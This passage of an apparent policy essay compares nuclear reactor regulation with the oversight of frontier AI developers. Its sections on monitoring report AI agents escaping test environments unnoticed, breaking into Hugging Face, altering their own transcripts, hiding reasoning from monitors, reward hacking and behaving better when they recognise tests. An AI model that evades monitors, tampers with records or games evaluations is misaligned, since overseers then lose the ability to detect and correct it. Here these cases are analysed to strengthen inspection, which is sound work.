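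Consider 10,000 of the chips that were standard in 2023, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. They would reach the European threshold in about a month:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, this run costs about $14 million, and a run at the American threshold costs about $140 million. Salaries, experiments and failed runs add much more. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above the European threshold, from roughly a dozen developers. Probably fewer than ten companies meet both of California's tests. The FRONTIER Act's verification rule, which starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would apply to fewer still. A regulator could therefore have fewer frontier developers to oversee than the NRC has reactor owners.

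That list will grow if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million run will cost $35 million in four years. Tests based on revenue or spending keep the list short, but they could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company might save most of the cost by training its model on a stronger model's answers.

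Frontier developers can also shut down their models, as long as the models run only on computers they control. They can cut off a customer or withdraw a model within hours. But Kierans and colleagues note that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, and that a system with broad permissions might establish itself on computers outside the company. Everyone would then know whose model it was, but the company might not be able to shut it down.

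American officials have relied on persuasion so far. In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that the voluntary accord on self-regulation, which company heads joined at the White House in September, has no effective means of enforcement. Congress could correct this serious weakness by passing a law. Much of the industry's leadership could fit in one room, which suggests that finding the companies would not be the main difficulty.

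### Models that anyone can download

People can download strong models from American, French and Chinese companies. In July 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights.

Kimi K2's trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model takes a server with several expensive chips, but people can rent one by the hour. Moonshot, which made the model, can't know everyone who has a copy or what they have changed, and deleting the original file from a website doesn't delete the copies.

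The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasts, a rule that covers only frontier developers controls each new ability for those months, and then anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The delay is still useful because software companies could use the newest models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But a few months is not long enough to prepare for every danger. For example, a city can't replace its water system's old computers that fast.

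A regulator could act before release, while the model still has one known owner, by requiring a license to publish the weights of any model above a certain level of ability. Users would then lose some of the benefits of open models, such as lower prices and the freedom to adapt a model or keep their data private. A national rule would also do little about models released abroad. Reactor regulators face a milder version of this problem. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders, but radiation usually weakens with distance, while users everywhere can download the same model with all its abilities.

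Some American companies already rely on foreign models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company heavily used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Members of Congress have introduced bills to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. The ban would address their concern about China, but it would not give a regulator more control over copies, because nobody could recall an American open-weight model either.

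Much of the industry wants more open models. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in July calling for wider adoption of open-weight models. More than 270 had signed by August 3.

Nuclear regulators do oversee some hazards with many owners. Hospitals, factories and drilling companies hold thousands of licenses for radioactive sources, and they sometimes lose a source. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took one from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic. It contaminated 249 people, four of whom died. Licensing still reduces such accidents, so it can help even when a hazard has many owners. But people can keep copying a downloaded model, while a lost source remains one object that searchers can eventually find and lock away.

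### Trout's liability and insurance scheme

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, proposes adapting the Price-Anderson system to AI. Frontier developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict (victims would not have to prove negligence), exclusive (victims could claim only from the developer) and capped, and they would have to buy insurance for it.

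The main reason for compulsory insurance is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. Spending $100 million a year to remove the risk would benefit society but not the developer. An insurance premium based on the full damage would make removing the risk worthwhile for the developer too.

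Trout adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they hesitate less. An insurance premium would replace their own estimate of the risk with an insurer's. Insurers would probably have to pool their money, as they did for reactors, and would then have little reason to compete by being lenient. Trout expects them to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. He presents insurance as an aid to regulation, not a full substitute for it.

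Raising enough money would be difficult. Trout gives $200 billion as an example of a liability cap above which raising the cap further would probably not make developers more careful. If five developers shared that sum through a second tier like the reactor operators', each would owe $40 billion. Matching the reactor operators' $15 billion would take $3 billion each, about what the smallest companies covered by the FRONTIER Act's verification rule spend on AI in a year. A disaster might also bankrupt several developers at once, or lead the government to shut down the companies that owed the money. Trout expects the government to cover what private insurers can't, much as it provided almost 90 percent of the original cover for reactors.

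Insurers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which incidents are eligible and how much cover each level of severity requires. A nuclear policy covers harm from nuclear material, which instruments can detect. Reddy notes that causation is also a problem for AI, because if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, several other people may have contributed. He suggests laws that require records and presume causation in certain cases. Causation is hard to prove for radiation too, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. The last lawsuit over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did not end until 2003.

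Trout's scheme also assigns liability differently from nuclear law. Price-Anderson channels claims to the company that runs the plant, not to the manufacturer that designed it. This distinction hardly matters when a developer serves its own model, because it is both manufacturer and operator. With an open-weight model, the developer resembles the manufacturer, and the operators may be thousands of unknown people. Kierans and colleagues think developers should stay responsible for downstream misuse, since nuclear operators can be liable for harm by third parties if they fail to provide adequate security. Under such a rule, few insurers would cover an open release of a very capable model. That might be the right outcome for the most dangerous models, but lawmakers should make that decision openly instead of leaving it to the price of insurance.

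### Whether AI companies could regulate themselves

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in October 2026, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj wants AI companies to follow the nuclear industry's example and regulate themselves before they seriously damage their reputations. He calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, much as Rees described the utilities. He cites incidents in which companies have already lost control of their models, including one in which an AI system hacked an Australian government healthcare website. He considers government regulation essential but thinks companies could act sooner.

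The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because a disaster at one AI company could subject all of them to strict laws and public anger. But Bhardwaj also writes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, a pressure the utilities did not face. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run its plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a company that delays a model may lose both to a rival that doesn't.

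Developers could still share information about escapes, attacks and failed safeguards without revealing how they train their models, and they could let a joint team inspect their security. For that team to work as INPO does, every frontier developer would have to be a member, and a regulator would have to be prepared to act when a member ignored the team's warnings. The September accord provides neither an industry inspectorate nor a regulator of that kind.

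A compulsory insurance pool could make self-regulation more likely to succeed, because developers would have to pay for their rivals' accidents and would want to know how careful those rivals were. American law could require every large developer that does business in the United States to join. The requirement would have much less effect on a foreign developer that only posts its weights online, and almost none on the people who download them.

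## Hardware that can be inspected

Regulators, insurers and industry teams can judge a company only by what their inspectors can examine. To check whether something is safe, inspectors need to be able to reach it, measure its state, and tell from the measurements whether it is safe. They can do all three for most parts of a reactor. AI developers can reach and measure a model far more completely than anyone can a reactor, but nobody can yet tell from those measurements whether the model is safe.

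### How inspectors check a reactor

Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed inspectors at power plants full time, usually at least two per site. These resident inspectors have offices at the plant, and the owner must give them the same access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector is on the way. The resident inspectors watch tests, read reports of breakdowns and walk through the buildings, and specialists visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. Inspectors can examine only a sample of a plant's thousands of pumps and valves, so the owner does most of the checking, and the NRC checks how well the owner does it.

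Emergency equipment stands idle most of the time, which means a fault can stay hidden until someone needs the machine. Operators therefore test it on a schedule set by the license. In a typical monthly test, a crew starts an emergency diesel generator and makes it carry an electrical load for at least an hour. If hidden faults appear at random, each one lasts on average for half the interval between tests:

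average chance that the machine is out of action ≈ (hidden faults per year) × (years between tests) / 2

For a machine that develops one hidden fault every ten years, the result is 0.4 percent with monthly tests and 5 percent with yearly ones. The machine also has to be tested in its ordinary state. If a crew greases a valve just before timing it, the test won't show how the valve would have worked the day before. Engineers call this preconditioning, and the NRC restricts it.

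To find cracks inside a weld, a technician presses a probe against the metal and sends in a pulse of high-frequency sound. A crack reflects part of the pulse, and the delay of the echo gives the distance:

distance to the crack = speed of sound in the metal × delay / 2

Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 meters a second, so a crack that returns an echo after 20 millionths of a second is about 59 millimeters away. Engineers compare the crack's size with a table of permitted sizes. If the crack is too large, they either repair it or calculate how fast it will grow and show that the metal will hold until the next examination. To qualify to do these examinations, technicians have to find cracks in practice blocks without knowing where the cracks are.

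Ultrasonic examination can reveal problems nobody predicted, because a crack reflects sound whatever caused it. In late 2021, examinations at the Civaux plant in France found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes where engineers had not expected that kind of damage. The owner, EDF, took about a dozen reactors out of service to look for more.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In the spring of 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cooling water seeping through cracks in some of the nozzles, the metal tubes that control rods pass through into the top of the reactor vessel. According to Lochbaum (2015), in *Plato’s Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*, the NRC told the owners of similar reactors in August to check their nozzles, but let the reactors keep running for months, in some cases more than a year, before the checks were done.

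One of those reactors was Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. When workers finally examined and began repairing the nozzles in early 2002, they found a cavity beside one of them. Leaking water, which contains boric acid, had eaten through the vessel's six-inch steel head over about six years. Only a stainless steel lining a quarter of an inch thick still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the lining could have burst after as little as two more months of operation.

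Workers could reach the head whenever the plant shut down to refuel. They had seen crusts of boric acid there for years but had not removed them all, so nobody could see the steel underneath. The structure above the head left only small openings to look through, and the owner, FirstEnergy, kept postponing a plan to cut larger ones. Rust particles were also clogging air filters elsewhere in the containment building. NRC inspectors knew about some of these symptoms but did not connect them with the vessel. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for an examination, then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

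FirstEnergy paid a record fine of $5.45 million. In 2006, it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the earlier inspections and paid another $28 million.

Lochbaum adds that unsuitable paint and coatings inside the plant's containment could have come loose in an accident and clogged the pit from which the emergency pumps draw water. The NRC had justified the delay over cracked nozzles partly by arguing that emergency pumps would replace any lost water. It had justified a delay over clogged pits, a problem at 69 of the 104 American reactors, by arguing that a large leak was unlikely. Davis-Besse had both problems, and each weakened the safeguard that the NRC had relied on to justify the delay over the other.

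A tight schedule, an awkward view and false assurances from the owner delayed the discovery. There was no scientific difficulty, since anyone who had cleaned the head would have seen the hole and known that it was dangerous. Permission to inspect is not enough unless somebody also has a duty to inspect a particular part by a particular date.

### What researchers can read from a model

A developer can read every weight in a model exactly and as often as it likes. It can also record the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular input. Reactor engineers have much less access to a running core, because heat and radiation keep out people and many instruments. An outside inspector would need legal permission to see a closed model's weights, but could examine them safely and without shutting the model down.

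A weld inspector can look up the largest crack allowed in a pipe, but no table gives the permitted values of an AI model's weights, and a dangerous behavior may depend on millions of them. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model's internal numbers do. For years, its most ambitious goal was to break a whole network down into understandable parts and show how they produce its behavior.

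Anthropic's interpretability team has largely stopped pursuing a complete account of a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favors research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and more urgent uses for interpretability had appeared. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what had led to each decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. A regulator can't sensibly make a full explanation a condition of a license when two leading teams have set that goal aside.

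Narrower measurements are more promising. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company, which specializes in interpretability, built probes to detect the signal while a model runs. A probe is a small formula fitted to examples, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

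score = (w₁ × activation 1) + (w₂ × activation 2) + …

The probe raises an alarm if the score passes a set level. The rarer cheating is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose an agent cheats on one task in 1,000, and a probe flags 95 percent of the cheating tasks and 1 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 tasks, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 is correct, but reviewers have about 1,100 tasks to check instead of 100,000. These numbers are invented, but any alarm for a rare event has this problem with false alarms.

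A probe can find only what its makers trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. The researchers train one copy of the model they want to study to turn a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more the description must have captured.

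This check is incomplete, because a description could help to rebuild the activations and still mislead a human reader, and the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. They also had AI agents try to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it. This test resembles qualifying a weld technician on a block with a hidden crack, but it provides weaker evidence. A crack in a practice block reflects sound much as a natural one does, while nobody knows how closely a planted fault in a model resembles one that arises by accident.

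According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers have relied more on a simpler source, the chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps that most leading models write out before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text for signs that an agent intends something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. They warned that it would still miss some misbehavior, and asked developers to consider how their design choices might make the text less informative.

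A model's chain of thought is most informative if the model needs it to solve hard problems and can't easily control what it shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's report *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control as reassuring. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evidence that both properties were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked them in the institute's tests of unreleased models and found that some of these properties were declining faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

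A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The result does not show how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

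AISI also asked models to try to escape simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

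Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes to a model's architecture let it do more without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it controls what it writes, imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would work. They still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and asked all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

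These findings complicate OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity. A limit could help monitors by keeping models dependent on written reasoning. But Kaplan expects the limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could give models more control over what they write. A regulator would need to measure both effects to know whether the limit had helped.

Monitoring requires more than informative text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last of which is that the monitor recognizes the harm described in the text. If each condition held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77 percent of the time. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition so that a developer can find where monitoring first failed.

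Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let others see, found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and that some of Anthropic's newest models omitted it by default. To check a developer's monitors, a regulator would need more access than paying customers have.

One of the escapes in the summer of 2026 resembles Davis-Besse. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those agents. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) adds that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations either. The outside investigators,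 from METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run that model.

Anyone who saw the hole at Davis-Besse would have understood it, but Henry concedes that the tools for reading activations in such a long and complex episode are immature. The AI evidence was also less trustworthy. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways. At Davis-Besse, people gave the NRC false information, but the corroded steel still showed what had happened. An investigator of AI needs records that the AI system cannot change.

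### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, its failures disappear from the results but not from the world. In the simplest case, where a model never fails in a test it recognizes:

failure rate in tests = failure rate when unaware × (1 − share of tests recognized)

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks when it doesn't know it is being tested, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and never fails those. It will appear to fail only once in 10,000 tasks, and more tests of the same kind will only estimate that wrong rate more precisely. If the model recognizes every test, the tester will see no failures, and after enough trials the 3/n rule will give an upper bound below the true failure rate.

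Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and turn up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

AI models can pick up signs of a test without anyone programming them to. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested, although its text did not mention this.

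A test misleads when a model behaves better in it than in real use. Suspicion alone does not make a test worthless, because a model that suspects a test everywhere might behave well everywhere. Researchers can compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct under monitoring in ordinary use, as the researchers with portable instruments did for cars. They can also use internal signals to check whether the model behaves worse when it seems less suspicious. But the first method exposes the public to whatever the tests missed, and the second depends on tools that researchers do not yet fully trust. Until one of these methods works well, a passing result from a model that can recognize tests deserves less weight than the same result from a diesel generator.

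### What chips and data centers can show

AI runs on hardware that an inspector can visit. A data center with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts and has large cooling equipment on its roof or grounds, so it is difficult to hide. Inspectors who know the number and speed of its chips can calculate the most training it could have done in a given period. For 100,000 standard 2023 chips, the limit for 90 days is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or three times the threshold in California's law. An electricity meter can show whether the chips were busy, but not whether they were training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions.

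In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips had been used to train. Chips would occasionally record the weights they were holding. The developer would declare its training runs and keep detailed records of them, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to check that it led to the recorded weights. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If a secret run used a tenth of a company's chips, a random sample of 50 would include none of those chips with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200.

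Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared such schemes with how countries verify nuclear weapons treaties. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those arms control had already overcome. For example, companies might not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Baker's rough estimates put the direct cost of inspections at or below what countries already accept for nuclear material. The preparation would be substantial, though, because researchers would have to develop affordable checks that don't expose companies' secrets, and the rules would work only if nobody could get around them by using ordinary consumer chips.

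Baker reviewed the nuclear record and found no known major failure by the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of treaty. But an earlier, weaker system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. AI inspectors could make the same mistake by checking registered data centers thoroughly and overlooking chips that never reached them, so they would have to track chips from the factory onward.

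One method for locating chips relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometers away, because no signal could travel farther and back in that time. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of confirming their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that data center operators could use to track their chips.

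More complete systems are still mostly proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and other researchers, describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined cheat.

Even perfect verification of this kind would resemble nuclear safeguards more than reactor safety inspection. Safeguards inspectors count uranium and plutonium to check that none has gone into weapons, but their count does not show whether a reactor's cooling works. Likewise, a count of training operations does not show what a model learned. The same number of operations could train a model that predicts protein shapes or one that breaks into computers. A developer can also change a finished model's behavior with a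 short round of further training on few chips. The count is also becoming harder to interpret, because models in reinforcement learning spend much of the computing power writing answers for a program to score, which looks much like serving customers.

Baker gives an example of a rule that would go further by requiring training to stop once a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability. Records from the chips might prove that the developer ran the test on the right weights at the right time. The score could still misrepresent the model's ability if the test was poorly designed or the model detected that it was being tested.

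Records of computing can still help a regulator find out whether a company has trained an undeclared model or kept training during an agreed pause. Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system whose powers governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and international inspectors began with research reactors before they gained access to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

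## Software and AI inside nuclear plants as a test case

Nuclear plants allow a narrower comparison than the usual one between reactors and AI, where the technology, companies, regulator and law usually all differ. Since the 1970s, plant owners have been replacing some electrical hardware with software, and some now want to use learned models too. Only the component changes, while the regulator, operators, sites and physics stay the same. This history shows what regulators did when a component no longer suited the tools they had developed for hardware. It is an imperfect test case for advanced AI, because the software that protects a reactor is small and does one job.

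### Why identical programs fail together

The most important software in a plant belongs to the protection system, which shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. The system typically has three or four channels that do the same job. Each channel compares readings such as pressure and temperature with set limits, and the system acts when a reading is past its limit in two channels. Older channels make this comparison with electrical circuits, while digital channels use a program.

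Programs don't wear out the way circuits do. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a mistake in a program is there from the first day and stays hidden until some input triggers it. Failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If four channels run the same program and all receive an input that triggers a mistake, all four fail at the same moment. For such mistakes, β, the fraction of failures that disable every machine in a group, is close to 1.

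Analog channels could also fail together, but a 1994 NRC report explained that engineers could usually assume a slow cause, such as corrosion or early wear. Regular testing had a good chance of finding the first corroded relay before the others failed, whereas software failures come without this kind of early warning.

### What testing can establish

Butler and Finelli took a typical target for systems on which lives depend: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. To observe even one failure, testers would have to wait a very long time:

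| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Programmers also improve a program by fixing mistakes as they find them, but extrapolating from one experiment suggests that reaching the target this way would take far too long. In that experiment, which Butler and Finelli reanalyzed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 mistakes to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

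Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, perhaps because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. Butler and Finelli added that even long tests can miss shared failures. Versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for 100 years without doing so, yet that rate could be over 300 times what independence implied.

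Reactor protection is easier to test than Butler and Finelli's example, which was closer to a flight computer making ten decisions a second. They calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 16 days. A reactor's shutdown system has to act only about once a year. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At one simulation a minute, the test would take three weeks.

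But the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones, and they can't reveal the mistake if the designers misunderstood an accident and the program does exactly what they asked. Testing can therefore support a claim of one failure in 10,000 much better than one in a billion. The computer scientist Bev Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that anyone can scientifically claim only "relatively modest" reliability for software.

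### A backup instead of a failure rate

Experts have disagreed about whether software has a failure probability at all. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) listed the options for analysts doing a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The Council is a scientific advisory body separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts could estimate a probability from tests and expert judgment, or assume that the software never fails or always fails. They could also give up on PRA for the plant, which the committee thought impractical. Many analysts left software out of their fault trees, which amounts to assuming that it never fails.

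The committee preferred an estimate and thought that estimating software failures was not very different from estimating other rare events. One member, Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with 27 versions, disagreed with that conclusion.

By then the NRC had adopted a rule that did not depend on settling the dispute. *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives the NRC commissioners' 1993 decision. An applicant had to show that the plant could cope with each accident in its safety report even if a shared fault occurred in the digital system. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or an equivalent one, with documented reasons to think that the same fault would not disable both. Operators also needed displays and manual controls independent of the computers.

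The commissioners softened the rule by letting applicants use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones required for design basis accidents. The backup also did not have to meet the strictest equipment standards if it was good enough for the job. Applicants still had to plan almost as if software always fails. Britain's Sizewell B plant has a similar arrangement, with a second shutdown system that does not use computers. The plant's owner tested the computerized protection system extensively, although, according to the National Research Council, the regulator reportedly did not require a failure rate.

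A backup helps only if it is really different from the system it backs up. The National Research Council told the NRC not to rely on "nameplate" diversity, meaning different programming languages, teams or manufacturers. It favored functional diversity, in which, for example, one system shuts the reactor down when pressure is too high and another does so when the neutron count is too high. It also concluded that nobody could establish that two programs doing the same job were diverse. This conclusion matters for AI developers who plan to guard one language model with another company's, since the two may have learned from much the same text.

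### Risk arguments without a failure rate

Nearly 30 years later, the NRC's staff still could not reliably estimate the probability of shared software failures. Dorman (2022), the agency's senior staff official, told the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that experience was "insufficient to establish confidence" in such estimates. Dorman nevertheless proposed accepting arguments based on risk, which was possible because analysts can calculate how much harm the software would do if it failed every time.

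Suppose a digital system has to open a valve after an event that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. If the software fails, operators can open the valve by hand, but they are too late one time in 200. If the software never worked, this would add the following to the core damage frequency:

0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.0000005

That is one accident in two million reactor-years. Under NRC guidance, an increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small, so the plant might not need an automatic backup. If the event happened once a year, the result would be one accident in 200 reactor-years, and the plant would clearly need the backup. These numbers are invented, but the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) describes similar guidance, in which analysts assume the shared failure occurs and calculate the change in risk.

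The commissioners approved the change in May 2023, and Veil (2023) sent the new policy to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. An applicant may show that a shared failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can limit its effects, or that the failure adds little risk. If the failure would add significant risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the plant still needs a diverse backup. For the most important systems, Dorman ruled out claims that careful design had lowered the probability of a shared failure by a calculated amount.

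The data have improved only a little since then. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched the reports that American plants filed with the NRC from 2016 to 2023. They found 43 failures of digital systems, 20 of them related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6 percent of the total. A wider industry database listed 636 probable digital failures since 1997, but the cause was unknown for 61 percent of those that involved software. Liu and colleagues still could not calculate routine failure rates, because the records do not consistently show how many devices plants had, how long they ran or how often they had to act. The nuclear industry has not consistently collected these figures despite its strict reporting duties, and AI incident databases lack them too.

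Measured failure rates were therefore less essential to licensing than they first appeared. The NRC could license software without them because it could calculate what the rest of the plant would do if the software failed. That calculation depended on stable physics and a list of accidents, neither of which changed when software replaced hardware.

### What nuclear regulators say about learned models

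A learned model removes something that written code still offered, which is the chance to read the program and check its logic. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, set out a joint view, though not as formal requirements or guidance. They sorted uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts:

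| | People decide with the AI's help | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Helping to design or maintain safety systems: people have time to check, but a missed error could be serious | Controlling or protecting the reactor: the AI must work, or something more robust must limit the damage |
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Most freedom to use AI | More upkeep needed, because people have less time to step in |

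AI can also cause harm indirectly. The regulators imagine an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often. Each stop can force the reactor to shut down, so the safety systems have to operate more often than their designers intended.

The regulators wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. Anyone can count how many cracks an AI weld inspector misses in a set of test images, but that count may not apply to a different kind of weld, an example the regulators use, and it may go out of date if the developer retrains the model. The regulators suggest getting reliability from the surrounding design instead. Conventional equipment can limit the AI's outputs, and a simpler independent system can take over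 if the AI fails. Where neither would prevent a disaster, they think using AI would be very hard to justify.

They also doubt that a person watching the AI is a dependable backup. Reactor operators can memorize the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions. But they may stop checking an AI system that is usually right if they can't follow it step by step.

Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, reported that AI was spreading through nuclear work mostly without governance, and that the few published safety cases for AI in industries like nuclear concerned hypothetical systems. By July 2026, plants were using machine learning to monitor equipment and regulators were taking part in trial exercises on AI, according to Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026). Bye, a researcher at Norway's Halden project on people and technology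 in nuclear plants, did not think emergency shutdown systems were ready for AI, because the industry had been wary of using even ordinary software in them.

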